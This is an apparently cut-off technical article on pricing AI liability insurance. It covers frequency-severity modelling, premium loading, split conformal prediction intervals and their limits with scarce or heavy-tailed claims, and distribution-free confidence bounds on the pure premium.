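# Pricing AI liability insurance with distribution-free prediction intervals

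## How insurers turn claim counts and claim sizes into a premium

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a policyholder owes for harming someone else. AI liability insurance covers harm that an AI system causes. For example, a customer might sue a company whose chatbot misled them about a refund, or older applicants might sue a company whose hiring software screened them out. The insurer collects a fixed premium when the policy begins, before it knows what the policy will cost, so it has to forecast that cost to set the premium.

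In established lines such as motor insurance, actuaries (pricing specialists) typically work from three to seven years of claims, according to Sahasrabuddhe's *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, part of an open actuarial textbook. Insurers of AI have much less data, which is one reason to consider split conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a range around a forecast. The range contains the actual loss at a chosen rate, whatever the distribution of losses, provided that past and future policies are "exchangeable". How such a range could be used in pricing depends on how insurers set premiums.

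### Who buys AI liability cover

Developers build AI products, deployers use them in their business, and model providers supply the underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three need cover, though its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. The paper separates first-party losses, where an AI agent damages the policyholder's own data or operations, from liability, where the agent harms a customer, business partner or member of the public who then sues.

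The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported in March 2026 that many AI deployers lack cover for financial loss, defamation or data disclosure caused by AI outputs. Others may have silent cover, which they never asked for, because their policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research institute RAND read insurers' filings and found most insurers in this position. No insurer has charged a separate premium for silent cover.

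Demand for more explicit coverage looks strong, at least in surveys. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in the six largest markets. More than 90% thought their business needed insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though their answers didn't commit them to buying. For pricing, it matters more that interest was higher among firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. Insurers call it adverse selection when the firms most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. A premium based on the average firm is then too low for the firms that buy.

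### From incident to claim

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, whether or not anyone asks for money. A claim is a demand for payment under a policy. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook, also distinguishes the claim from the loss, which is the amount the insurer pays on it. An incident leads to a claim only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the AI system and pursues the company responsible, and that company has a policy that covers the harm.

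A count of incidents is a poor stand-in for a count of claims. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers hardly appear. According to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), analysts at the insurance data firm Verisk judged that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact, but many of those may not have led to claims. Claims also arrive late, so an insurer closing its books in December has to estimate the year's claims that nobody has reported yet.

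### Exposure, frequency and severity

Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the amount of activity that could have produced them. Actuaries measure that activity in exposure units. In home insurance, a unit is one house insured for one year, so a six-month policy counts as half a unit. In American workers' compensation, the usual unit is a hundred dollars of payroll. According to Sahasrabuddhe, a good unit should track the risk accurately, be easy for the insurer to determine at the outset, and leave the policyholder no way to manipulate it. Miles driven track the risk of a car accident better than car-years do, but insurers made little use of mileage until devices in the car could record it.

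AI cover has the same difficulty. A policy-year is easy to count, but one deployer's chatbot may hold a hundred conversations a day and another's a million. Usage would be a better unit, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track it. They also estimate that enterprise spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, so a policy-year may have covered several times as much activity at the end of that year as at the start.

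Claim severity is the cost of a claim, but some actuaries use the term for the average cost per claim on a policy. *Conformal prediction for frequency-severity modeling* (Graziadei, Marques and colleagues, 2024) analyses Belgian motor data in which one driver made four claims totalling 1,776.03. The table lists that driver's severity as 444.01, the average of the four claims.

Werner and Modlin give the example of an insurer with 2,000,000 exposure units, 100,000 claims and $300 million of losses. Its claim frequency is 5% and its average severity is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives a pure premium of $150 per unit, which is the expected claims cost before expenses, profit and any charge for risk.

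The same calculation works for a hypothetical AI portfolio. Suppose 1,000 similar deployers each buy a one-year policy with a limit of $1 million, the most the insurer will pay under that policy. Each policy produces an average of 0.02 claims a year, and the insurer pays an average of $200,000 per claim after applying the limit. The insurer should expect 20 claims and $4 million of losses a year, so the pure premium is $4,000 per policy.

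### Why insurers model counts and sizes separately

Predicting each policy's total cost directly is hard because most policies have no claims and the few claims vary widely in size. In the example, about 980 of the 1,000 policies will have no claim in a year, while the rest might cost anything from a few thousand dollars to a million. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019) describes this as normal for insurance data, where claim counts are plentiful but mostly zero, and claim sizes are scarce and have a long tail. Claim frequency and claim size also have different causes. How often a chatbot misstates a policy depends on its traffic and testing, while the cost of a misstatement depends on who relied on it and how a court judges the harm. If total losses rise by 10%, the insurer can't tell from the total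 alone whether claims have become more frequent or larger.

For counts, the usual starting point is the Poisson distribution. If a policy produces λ claims a year on average, the chance of exactly k claims is

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Actuaries then let the claim rate λ depend on the policyholder, usually through a regression that multiplies the rate by a factor for each characteristic and scales the result by exposure. If deployers whose agents can spend money had 1.5 times as many claims as the rest, λ for their policies would be 0.03 claims a year instead of 0.02, and a six-month policy would have 0.015 expected claims.

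A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but real claim counts usually vary more. The negative binomial distribution accounts for this by letting the Poisson rate vary at random. Its variance is m + m²/r, where m is the mean and a smaller r means the rate varies more. With 20 expected claims, the standard deviation is about 4.5 under the Poisson distribution and about 7.7 under a negative binomial with r = 10.

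The standard distributions for claim sizes are the gamma and log-normal, which exclude negative amounts and are skewed to the right. Only policies with at least one claim provide data for this model, so the example portfolio yields about 20 data points a year. When large claims are more common than a gamma distribution allows, actuaries use heavier-tailed distributions. *Frequency-Severity Experience Rating based on Latent Markovian Risk Profiles* (2021), for example, uses the generalized beta of the second kind.

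Machine learning has changed the models more than the practice of modelling claim counts and claim sizes separately. Boosted decision trees outperformed classical regressions when Henckaerts and colleagues tried both on Belgian data, and *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) also keeps the two parts separate. But as Graziadei and colleagues point out, these methods almost always return a single number without properly estimating how far off it might be.

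### The expected loss and its variance

Multiplying average count by average size looks obvious, but it rests on an assumption. Write N for the number of claims in a year and X for the cost of one, and let S be the total. If exactly n claims occur and their sizes do not depend on n, the expected total is n × E[X]. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The step fails if the number of claims is related to their size. Suppose that half of all years are calm, with 10 claims averaging $100,000, and the other half are bad, with 30 claims averaging $300,000. The average count is 20 and the average of the two yearly means is $200,000, so the formula gives $4 million. The true average is $5 million, because calm years cost $1 million and bad ones $9 million. Pooling all the claims before averaging corrects the mean, but the variance still leaves out the swing between years.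 AI losses could behave like this, since one faulty model update could produce both more claims and larger ones. Assuming independence is still common practice, as *Predictive Claim Scores for Dynamic Multi-Product Risk Classification in Insurance* (2019) notes, but actuaries also have models that relax this assumption.

The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) derives the variance under the further assumption that claim sizes are independent of one another and share a distribution:

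Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

The first term comes from not knowing how large the claims will be, the second from not knowing how many there will be. For Poisson counts E[N] and Var(N) both equal λ, and the expression shrinks to

Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

The formula squares the claim sizes, so a few large claims can account for most of the variance. In the example, the $1 million policy limit restricts this effect. With a mean claim of $200,000, the standard deviation of the annual total must lie between about $0.9 million, if every claim costs the same, and $2 million, if each claim costs either nothing or the full limit. It is about $1.26 million if the standard deviation of claim sizes equals their mean.

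That works out at $1,260 per policy, against a pure premium of $4,000. With only 100 such policies, the standard deviation would be $4,000 per policy, as large as the pure premium. Pooling more policies lowers the standard deviation per policy, but this benefit requires losses on different policies to be independent. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, which gives some reason to doubt that independence.

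### What deductibles and limits do

Few policies pay the whole of every loss. A deductible is an amount that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible d and a policy limit u, the insurer's payment on a loss X is

Y = min(max(X − d, 0), u)

If the deductible d is $25,000 and the limit u is $1 million, the insurer pays nothing on a $10,000 loss and $125,000 on a $150,000 loss. On a $3 million loss it pays $1 million, and the policyholder bears the other $2 million.

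The deductible changes both the number of claims the insurer pays and the size of each payment. It reduces every payment and eliminates the small ones, so if 30% of losses fell below a $25,000 deductible, 20 claims a year would become 14 payments. It also gives the policyholder a reason to be careful, which *3.4 Coverage Modifications*, from another edition of the open textbook, lists as one of a deductible's purposes. This arithmetic assumes that the deductible doesn't affect who buys the policy, but it may. O'Reilly's *8.6 The impact of deductibles on claim frequency* gives the example of drivers who choose a deductible because they rightly think they are unlikely to crash.

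A limit caps the largest payments without changing the number of claims. With no deductible, as in the running example, the average payment is the area under the curve P(X > x) from zero to the limit. Raising the limit adds the area between the old limit and the new one. If 5% of losses exceed $1 million and 3% exceed $2 million, raising the example's limit from $1 million to $2 million adds between $30,000 and $50,000 to the average payment, or $600 to $1,000 to the pure premium. To price that increase, the insurer has to know how often losses reach the range between the two limits, where it may have seen only one or two losses, or none.

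### From pure premium to premium

At $4,000 a policy the insurer would break even on claims, on average, and have nothing left for staff, brokers or shareholders. The loading covers these, along with a charge for uncertainty. Commissions, premium taxes and profit are usually a percentage of the premium itself, which is why Sahasrabuddhe divides by what remains after them:

Premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

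The profit rate depends on the return investors want on the capital that the insurer must hold in case premiums fall short. In Sahasrabuddhe's illustration, investors want 12% after tax, the tax rate is 30%, and the insurer writes $2 of premium for each $1 of capital, so it needs a pre-tax profit of 8.6% of premium. Investing the capital at 5% earns 2.5% of premium, and the premium must supply the other 6.1%. With variable expenses of 25% of premium and, say, $300 of fixed expenses per policy, the AI deployer pays $4,300 / (1 − 0.25 − 0.061), or about $6,240.

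Riskier lines need more capital. If the insurer could write only $1 of premium per $1 of capital, the same arithmetic would raise the price to about $6,840 with no change in expected claims. Insurers can also charge for variability directly by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. In the example, half a standard deviation adds about $630 per policy. Other options are to add a flat percentage or a multiple of the variance. An insurer that combines such a charge with a return on capital must avoid charging for the same risk twice. Insurers choose the multiple based on how much risk they will tolerate and what buyers will pay, since the claims data don't determine it.

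### Prediction intervals, exchangeability and heavy tails

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value at a stated rate, such as next year's number of claims nine times in ten. The rate at which it succeeds is its coverage rate, an unlucky term in a business where "coverage" already means the protection in a policy. If the example's counts really are Poisson with a mean of 20, the range from 13 to 28 claims will contain about 93% of years. (Whole numbers rarely allow exactly 90%.)

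A confidence interval for the mean, unlike a prediction interval, shows how precisely the insurer knows the long-run average. After ten years averaging 20 claims, a 90% confidence interval for that average runs from roughly 17.7 to 22.3. After a hundred such years, it would run from 19.3 to 20.7. The prediction interval would still be about 13 to 28, because more records don't reduce the random variation in next year's count. The insurer bases the pure premium on the average but needs enough capital to cover losses that vary from year to year.

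The range from 13 to 28 is only as reliable as the Poisson assumption. Conformal methods assume exchangeability instead of a particular distribution, which means that reordering the cases, including the future one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose that exactly one of three policies, two from last year and one from next year, produces a claim. Under exchangeability, each policy has a one-in-three chance of producing it. If next year's deployer has since given its chatbot authority to issue refunds, that policy's chance is probably higher, and the assumption fails.

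A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate totals and averages. As a crude illustration, suppose that 99 of 100 losses cost $50,000 each and one costs $15.05 million. The mean is $200,000, and the largest loss makes up three quarters of the total. An insurer that draws 20 losses at random from this distribution, a year's worth in the example, has an 82% chance of missing the large one. It would then estimate the mean at $50,000, a quarter of the true value, and would see no variation in its records to suggest a problem. A $1 million limit would reduce the insurer's average payment per loss to $59,500 and leave the policyholder with $14.05 million of the largest loss.

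## What split conformal prediction guarantees for insurance claims

Split conformal prediction measures a model's errors on cases it was not trained on and uses them to set the width of an interval around its next forecast. The coverage guarantee holds if the cases are exchangeable, but a useful interval also requires enough of them.

### From past errors to an interval

Suppose an insurer wants a 90% interval for the cost of a claim. For each past claim it has a cost Y and a list of features X, such as the deployer's industry and what the AI system does. It will accept a miss rate of α, here 10%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure:

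1. Split the past claims at random into a training set and a calibration set of n claims.
2. Fit any model to the training set, and write f(X) for its forecast.
3. For each calibration claim, compute the error R = |Y − f(X)|.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, take the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it q.
5. For a new claim, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

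The model can be a regression, a neural network or an underwriter's table of guesses. A poor model makes larger errors and so produces wider intervals, but the coverage rate is the same. The calibration claims have to stay out of the training set because a flexible model can nearly memorise its training claims, which would make its errors on them too small and the intervals too narrow.

For example, an insurer might have nine calibration claims with errors, in thousands of dollars, of 5, 12, 25, 35, 40, 60, 75, 90 and 150. For a 90% interval, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the largest error, $150,000. If the model forecasts $220,000 for a new claim, the interval runs from $70,000 to $370,000. For an 80% interval, q would be the eighth-smallest error, $90,000, and the interval would be narrower, from $130,000 to $310,000.

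### Why the coverage rate holds

The new claim also has an error, which the insurer can't see yet. If the new claim and the nine calibration claims are exchangeable, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new claim has it one time in ten. Otherwise, the new claim's error is at most $150,000 and its cost falls inside the interval. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the errors or the distribution they come from.

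The general proof has the same form. The insurer finishes the model before it looks at any calibration claim, then applies one formula to all n + 1 claims, so exchangeable claims have exchangeable errors. Assume for now that no two errors are equal. The rank of the new error among all n + 1 is then equally likely to be 1, 2 or any number up to n + 1. The new error is no larger than q exactly when its rank is k or lower, so, as long as k is no more than n,

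P(Y is in the interval) = k / (n + 1)

Rounding up adds less than one, so k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1) and less than (1 − α)(n + 1) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in the interval) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The probability is exactly 90% with nine calibration claims and 91/101, or about 90.1%, with 100. The upper bound matters because it shows that the interval is no wider than the model's errors require. An interval from zero to a billion dollars would satisfy the lower bound alone.

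Ties affect only the upper bound. A new error equal to q still falls inside the interval, so ties can raise the coverage rate but never lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie to the upper bound. This matters in the running example, where about 98% of the policies have a loss of exactly zero.

The proof doesn't require the claims to be independent. For instance, the same generous courts could affect all of them, provided those courts affect the new claim in the same way.

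The guarantee also holds for error measures other than the absolute difference. Insurers mostly worry about claims that cost more than predicted. With the signed error Y − f(X), the interval runs from zero to f(X) + q, so the only claims outside it are those that cost more than the upper limit. Hong (2025), in *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem*, builds one-sided intervals like this with a related conformal method. For skewed losses, the model can instead estimate, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the cost, and the calibration errors then move both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount. Each error measure gives the same guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of measure the most important decision in practice, because a bad one can make the intervals too wide to be informative.

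### The two-stage method

Graziadei and colleagues adapted the procedure to insurers' usual practice of modelling claim counts and claim sizes separately. For each policy they have features x, a number of claims d and an average cost per claim y, which they set to zero if the policy had no claims. After a random split into training and calibration policies, their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Fit a frequency model μ to all the training policies. It forecasts the number of claims from the features.
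2. Pick out the training policies that had at least one claim.
3. Fit a severity model ψ to those policies only. It forecasts the average cost per claim from the features and the actual number of claims.
4. For the same policies, compute how far the severity model was off, |y − ψ(x, d)|.
5. Fit a variability model σ to these differences. It forecasts how large an error to expect, again from the features and the number of claims.
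6. For every calibration policy, with or without claims, compute the scaled error r = |y − ψ(x, μ(x))| / σ(x, μ(x)).
7. Sort the scaled errors and take the one at rank k as q.
8. For a new policy, go q × σ(x, μ(x)) above and below the forecast ψ(x, μ(x)). If the lower end is negative, replace it with zero.

Scaling the errors lets the interval width differ between policies. Suppose q is 1.5, and the variability model expects errors of $40,000 for a shop's chatbot and $200,000 for a hospital's triage tool. The intervals extend $60,000 either side of the forecast for the shop and $300,000 for the hospital. Unscaled errors would give both policies the same width, probably too wide for the shop and too narrow for the hospital. Manna, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-free inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie loss*, suggest that scaled errors are also more likely to be exchangeable.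 But the proof works equally well for raw errors, so the gain comes from the varying widths.

Replacing a negative lower end with zero does not reduce the interval's coverage, because no claim has a negative cost. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, uses the same scaled interval and cut-off.

In step 6, the insurer uses the frequency model's predicted number of claims for each calibration policy, even though it knows the actual number, because it won't know the number for next year's policy. If it instead used the actual counts for past policies and forecast a cost of zero wherever the count was zero, about 98% of the calibration errors in the running example would be zero. Then q would also be zero, and a 90% interval for a new policy would shrink to a single point. The past errors would be small only because the insurer had used information that it lacks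 for the new policy.

With predicted counts, the insurer treats past and future policies the same way. After training, r is a fixed function of a policy's features and its average cost. Reordering the policies only reorders their errors, so if the policies are exchangeable, the errors are too. Marques (2023) proves this step for any such function in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. The rank argument then applies as before. In tests on motor and crop insurance, the two-stage intervals had coverage close to their 90% target.

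Using predicted counts can make the intervals wider than necessary, though they remain valid. The severity model was trained on policies with at least one claim, but in the running example it now receives a count of 0.02. A regression has to extrapolate to that value and may forecast badly.

### From cost per claim to a policy's annual loss

The two-stage interval covers the average cost per claim, but an insurer sets a premium for the whole policy. For the Belgian driver whose four claims averaged 444.01 euros, an interval from zero to 1,000 euros would count as a success, even though the claims cost the insurer 1,776.03 euros in total. Multiplying the interval by the predicted number of claims doesn't solve the problem, because if the frequency model had predicted 0.2 claims, the upper limit would fall to 200 euros.

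The insurer can instead predict S, the total it pays on a policy in a year, which may be zero. Let m(x) be the forecast of S, which could be the predicted number of claims times the predicted cost per claim, or the output of a single model of the total. The insurer fits the variability model σ(x) to |S − m(x)| on all the training policies, including those without claims, and computes r = |S − m(x)| / σ(x) on the calibration policies. The interval runs from m(x) − qσ(x), or zero if that is negative, to m(x) + qσ(x). The same proof applies because it doesn't depend on what Y measures. If m(x) is based on the wrong assumption that claim counts and claim sizes are unrelated, the intervals may be wider, but the coverage rate still holds.

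Manna and colleagues predict the total this way, using models based on the Tweedie distribution, which treats a policy's annual loss as the sum of a Poisson number of gamma-sized claims and so allows for many exact zeros. Its variance is proportional to the mean raised to a power p between 1 and 2. One of their scaled errors is therefore the prediction error divided by the forecast raised to the power p/2, so it needs no separate variability model. If p is 1.5, a policy with four times the expected loss gets an interval about 2.8 times as wide, before any cut-off at zero.

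When most policies have no loss, a conformal interval can meet its coverage target and still miss almost every policy with a claim. Suppose the 1,000 deployers in the running example look identical to the insurer, which forecasts a loss of $4,000 for each. About 98% of the calibration policies have no loss, so each of those has an error of $4,000. A 90% interval then runs from zero to $8,000, which contains every policy without a claim and almost none of the policies with one. Because so many errors are tied, its coverage is about 98% rather than 90%, and an "interval" containing only zero would have about the same coverage. *Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes* (2026) explains that measuring errors from an average forecast doesn't account for the cluster of zeros, which can make intervals needlessly wide.

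The insurer has to ask for a coverage rate above 98% to learn anything about the policies that have claims. A 99% upper bound on the annual loss has to contain the losses on about half of the policies with claims, and a 99.5% bound has to contain the losses on about three quarters of them.

### An average over policies and calibration sets

The guarantee is an average over both the policies that might come next and the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn.

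Suppose 80% of an insurer's policies cover customer-service chatbots and 20% cover hiring tools. If the intervals contain the loss for 95% of the chatbot policies but only 70% of the hiring policies, the overall coverage rate is 90%. A 90% guarantee then holds, even though the intervals miss the loss for 30% of the hiring policies. Statisticians call the overall rate marginal coverage and the rate for policies with particular features conditional coverage. Hong describes marginal validity as being right at the chosen rate overall, and conditional validity as being right at that rate each time the actuary makes a prediction.

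Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee the conditional rate for every possible policy and still give useful intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for features that vary continuously, such as a deployer's revenue. No past policy matches the new one exactly, so the insurer can't rule out from the data that deployers with precisely that revenue always lose $37, or always lose $1 million. A method that achieved a 90% rate for every revenue figure, whatever the distribution, would have to include each possible loss in its interval at least 90% of the time. For a policy with a $1 million limit, its intervals would be at least $900,000 long on average. That is at most 10% shorter than the range from zero to $1 million that the insurer already knows from the policy limit.

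An insurer can guarantee coverage for groups that it defines in advance, so Hong is a little too pessimistic in concluding that marginal validity is practically the best an actuary can hope for. For example, the insurer can sort the calibration policies into those for chatbots and those for hiring tools, then find a separate q for each group. The proof then applies within each group, so both get at least 90% coverage. However, each group needs enough calibration cases of its own.

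An insurer that can't say in advance which groups matter could run the procedure at 99% instead. At most 1% of policies would then fall outside their intervals. Even if all the misses fell in one group that made up a tenth of the portfolio, that group's coverage rate would still be at least 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this crude approach is close to the best available for protecting every group of a given size when nothing is assumed about the distribution.

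The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. An insurer draws one calibration set and may use it for thousands of policies, so if the errors in it happen to be small, all of those intervals will be too narrow. Marques shows that, without ties, the coverage rate over a very long run of future cases varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the model or the data. Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the proof. With nine calibration claims and a 90% target, the chance that the long-run rate is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

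Using the same calibration errors to set every interval also makes misses cluster. If the insurer uses those nine errors to set 90% intervals for next year's 20 claims, the chance that six or more claims fall outside their intervals is about 8%. It would be about 1% if the misses were independent.

More calibration data reduces this variation, but slowly. Marques calculates that an insurer needs 128 calibration cases to be 95% sure that the long-run coverage rate of a 90% interval is within five percentage points of its target, and 3,448 to be 95% sure that it is within one point. If the cases are claims and the insurer sees 20 a year, collecting 128 would take between six and seven years, and collecting 3,448 would take about 172 years.

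### How many calibration cases an insurer needs

With too few cases, the procedure gives no finite upper bound. For the nine errors from the worked case, a 95% interval requires the error at rank ⌈0.95 × 10⌉ = 10, but there are only nine, so q is infinite by convention. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the guarantee is then trivially true, since the interval includes every possible value. If the policy has a limit, that limit is the upper bound on the insurer's payment.

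For q to be finite, k can't exceed n. This requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1 − α) / α

Split conformal prediction needs at least 9 calibration cases to give a finite interval at 90% coverage, 99 at 99%, and 199 at 99.5%, the level that the European Union's Solvency II rules use for insurers' capital. A better model doesn't reduce these minimums, because they depend only on the miss rate.

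Hong's formula always gives a finite upper bound because it never uses a rank above n, the number of past claims. With 100 past claims, the bound is the largest of them after an adjustment for features. A new claim will exceed it about one time in 101, roughly twice as often as a 99.5% bound allows. The formula therefore also needs at least 199 past claims for its 99.5% guarantee to hold.

Only claims count as cases for an interval on claim size. The running example's 1,000 policies produce about 20 claims a year, so collecting 9 calibration claims takes about half a year, 99 takes five years and 199 takes ten. The insurer also needs claims to train the model, and if it splits claims evenly between training and calibration, collecting 199 for calibration takes twenty years. Separate guarantees for groups take longer. If hiring tools account for a fifth of the claims, collecting 199 calibration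 claims for them alone would take about 50 years.

With the minimum number of calibration claims, which is 199 for a 99.5% target, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single claim determines the upper bound for every future one. There is also about a 13.5% chance that the true long-run coverage rate is below 99%, which would mean more than twice as many misses as the insurer intended.

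Some conformal methods use scarce data more efficiently by training and calibrating on the same cases. Full conformal prediction, from which split conformal derives, treats the new case like the others by refitting the model for every value that the new loss might take, which is slow for complicated models. Graziadei and colleagues offer a faster method for random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the policies, so the insurer can test each policy on the trees that were not trained on it. The forecast for a new policy uses all the trees, so this method treats the new policy only approximately like the others. With either method, a finite 99.5% bound still requires at least 199 cases.

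When the interval is for a policy's annual loss, every policy counts as a case, including those without claims. The insurer in the running example therefore reaches the minimum number of cases in its first year. If it uses 500 of its 1,000 policies for calibration, k at 99.5% is 499, so q is the second-largest error. But only about ten of those 500 policies will have had a claim, so the bound still depends on very few losses.

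Insurers could reach 199 claims sooner by pooling their records or using older claims. These claims would have to be exchangeable with next year's, unless the insurer used a method for non-exchangeable data, such as the weighted version of conformal prediction in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The same requirement applies to an insurer that collects its own claims for ten years, and its oldest calibration claims would come from AI systems a decade older than the ones it was insuring.

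## Why a valid interval is not yet a premium, and what heavy tails change

Suppose for now that past and future policies are exchangeable. The insurer in the running example can then put a valid interval around each policy's annual loss, but that doesn't give it a premium. The pure premium is the mean loss, while a conformal interval bounds a single outcome, and a bound on one doesn't imply a bound on the other.

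### A valid interval that contains only zero

Because about 98% of policies have no loss, a 90% interval for a policy's annual loss can be valid and still run from zero to zero. The insurer gets this interval if it forecasts zero for every policy and uses the actual loss as the error. About 490 of 500 calibration errors are then zero, including the 451st smallest, which sets the interval's upper end. If the insurer charged that upper end as the premium, it would collect nothing and pay out $4 million a year.

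Raising the coverage rate increases the upper bound but does not make it a better price. Suppose four claims in five cost $100,000 and the fifth costs $600,000, which keeps the average at $200,000. Only about 0.4% of policies then lose more than $100,000 in a year, so the exact 99.5% upper bound is $100,000, or 25 times the $4,000 pure premium. If the large claims cost $1 million each, the pure premium would rise to $5,600, and if they cost $150,000 each, it would fall to $2,200. The bound would stay at $100,000 in both cases.

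Real claims show the same gap. In *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims*, Hong (2026) analyses 1,340 car injury claims with a mean of $5,954. Three quarters of them cost $3,995 or less, and the largest cost $1.07 million, about 13% of the total. A conformal 90% upper bound that ignores the claimants' features is about $8,090. If the largest claim had been ten times as big, the mean would have risen to about $13,100, well above the bound. The bound wouldn't have changed, because it depends on that claim's rank and not on its size.

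The interval and the policy limit together bound the pure premium, but very loosely. If at most 10% of policies have any loss, and none can cost the insurer more than $1 million, the pure premium is at most $100,000. To do better, the insurer has to estimate the mean directly.

### Why losses without a maximum defeat every method

The insurer would like an upper confidence limit on the pure premium, meaning a figure calculated from its records that is at least as high as the true mean loss in, say, 95% of data sets. Conformal intervals work for any loss distribution, but Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful upper confidence limit on the mean does unless losses have a maximum.

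Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any valid confidence interval for the mean has infinite expected length when the data are unbounded in both directions. Losses are never negative, but half of the proof still applies to them. It implies that a 95% upper limit valid for every loss distribution must be infinite in at least 95% of data sets.

In the running example, the insurer has records of 1,000 policy-years, and the true pure premium is $4,000. Suppose a second world is identical except that one policy in 100,000 loses $1 billion. These losses add $10,000 to the pure premium, raising it to about $14,000. But the chance that even one of them appears among 1,000 records is only about 1%. If none appears, the records look exactly as they would in the first world.

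A distribution-free method has to work in both worlds, so in the second its upper limit must reach $14,000 in at least 95% of data sets. Since the two worlds produce different records only about 1% of the time, the limit must also reach $14,000 in at least 94% of data sets from the first world, where $4,000 would have been enough. The figure of $1 billion was arbitrary. If one policy in 10 million lost $1 trillion, the pure premium would rise by $100,000, and the records would have a one in 10,000 chance of including such a loss. Making the loss rarer and larger can raise the required limit above any amount.

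Nobody expects a trillion-dollar claim over a refund chatbot, but ruling one out requires an assumption about the distribution that 1,000 records can't justify. A conformal interval doesn't need that assumption because it doesn't have to contain every possible loss. If the next policy has a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss, leaving that loss out of the interval hardly affects the coverage rate, but leaving it out of the mean lowers the expected loss by $10,000.

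An insurer can still set a lower limit on the mean loss. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) points out that a known lower endpoint, here zero, is enough to do this, and lists insurance losses among the uses. Unseen losses can raise the mean without bound but can't lower it much. If the insurer's 1,000 policy-years contain 20 claims of $200,000 each, it can be 95% confident that the pure premium is at least about $2,700, assuming only that the policy-years are independent draws from one distribution. The insurer can therefore learn from its data alone that a premium is too low, but never that it is high enough.

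Some statisticians assume a limit on the distribution's moments instead of a maximum loss, as in *Can we have it all?* (2025). This assumption restricts how heavy the tail can be, and an insurer with 20 claims a year has little data to check it.

### What a policy limit buys, and what it costs

Unlike most statisticians, an insurer can set a maximum on the quantity it is estimating, by writing a limit into the contract. With a $1 million limit, the payment on a policy lies between zero and $1 million, however large the underlying loss. This holds only if the limit applies to everything the insurer pays in the year. Some liability policies pay legal defence costs on top of the limit, so the total payment has no maximum.

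The oldest distribution-free limit for capped losses comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With n policy-years, a policy limit u and a miss rate α, the upper limit on the pure premium is

average loss + u × √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

For 1,000 policy-years and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0387, so the margin is about $38,700. Adding this to an average loss of $4,000 gives an upper limit of $42,700. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, reducing it to $1,000 would take about 1.5 million policy-years, or 1,500 years of the example portfolio.

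Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it depends only on the limit and the number of records. A portfolio with no claims gets the same margin as one in which half the policies lose $1 million. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the interval as quite conservative for some distributions, and rare claims are such a case. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance V of the recorded losses. In its standard form the margin is

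√(2V ln(2/α) / n) + 7u ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

If the records contain 20 claims of $200,000 each, the first term is about $2,400 and the second about $8,600, for a total of $11,000. The second term is a charge for losses that the insurer could have suffered but hasn't yet seen, and it doesn't depend on the claims.

A better method has only recently become available. Gaffke proposed it in 2005 but could not prove that it always worked. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, report that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it in full for independent data. In insurance terms, the upper limit is calculated like this:

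1. Add to the 1,000 real policy-years one imaginary policy that lost the full $1 million.
2. Give the 1,001 policies random weights that sum to one, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and compute the weighted average loss.
3. Repeat this many times and take the value that 95% of the averages fall below.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) replaces the repeated draws with a direct calculation that takes under a millisecond. In the example, the upper limit is about $7,420, a margin of about $3,400. Roughly $1,000 of that margin comes from the imaginary policy, and the rest comes from random variation in the claims.

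| Method | Margin after 1,000 policy-years | Policy-years needed for a $1,000 margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $38,700 | 1.5 million |
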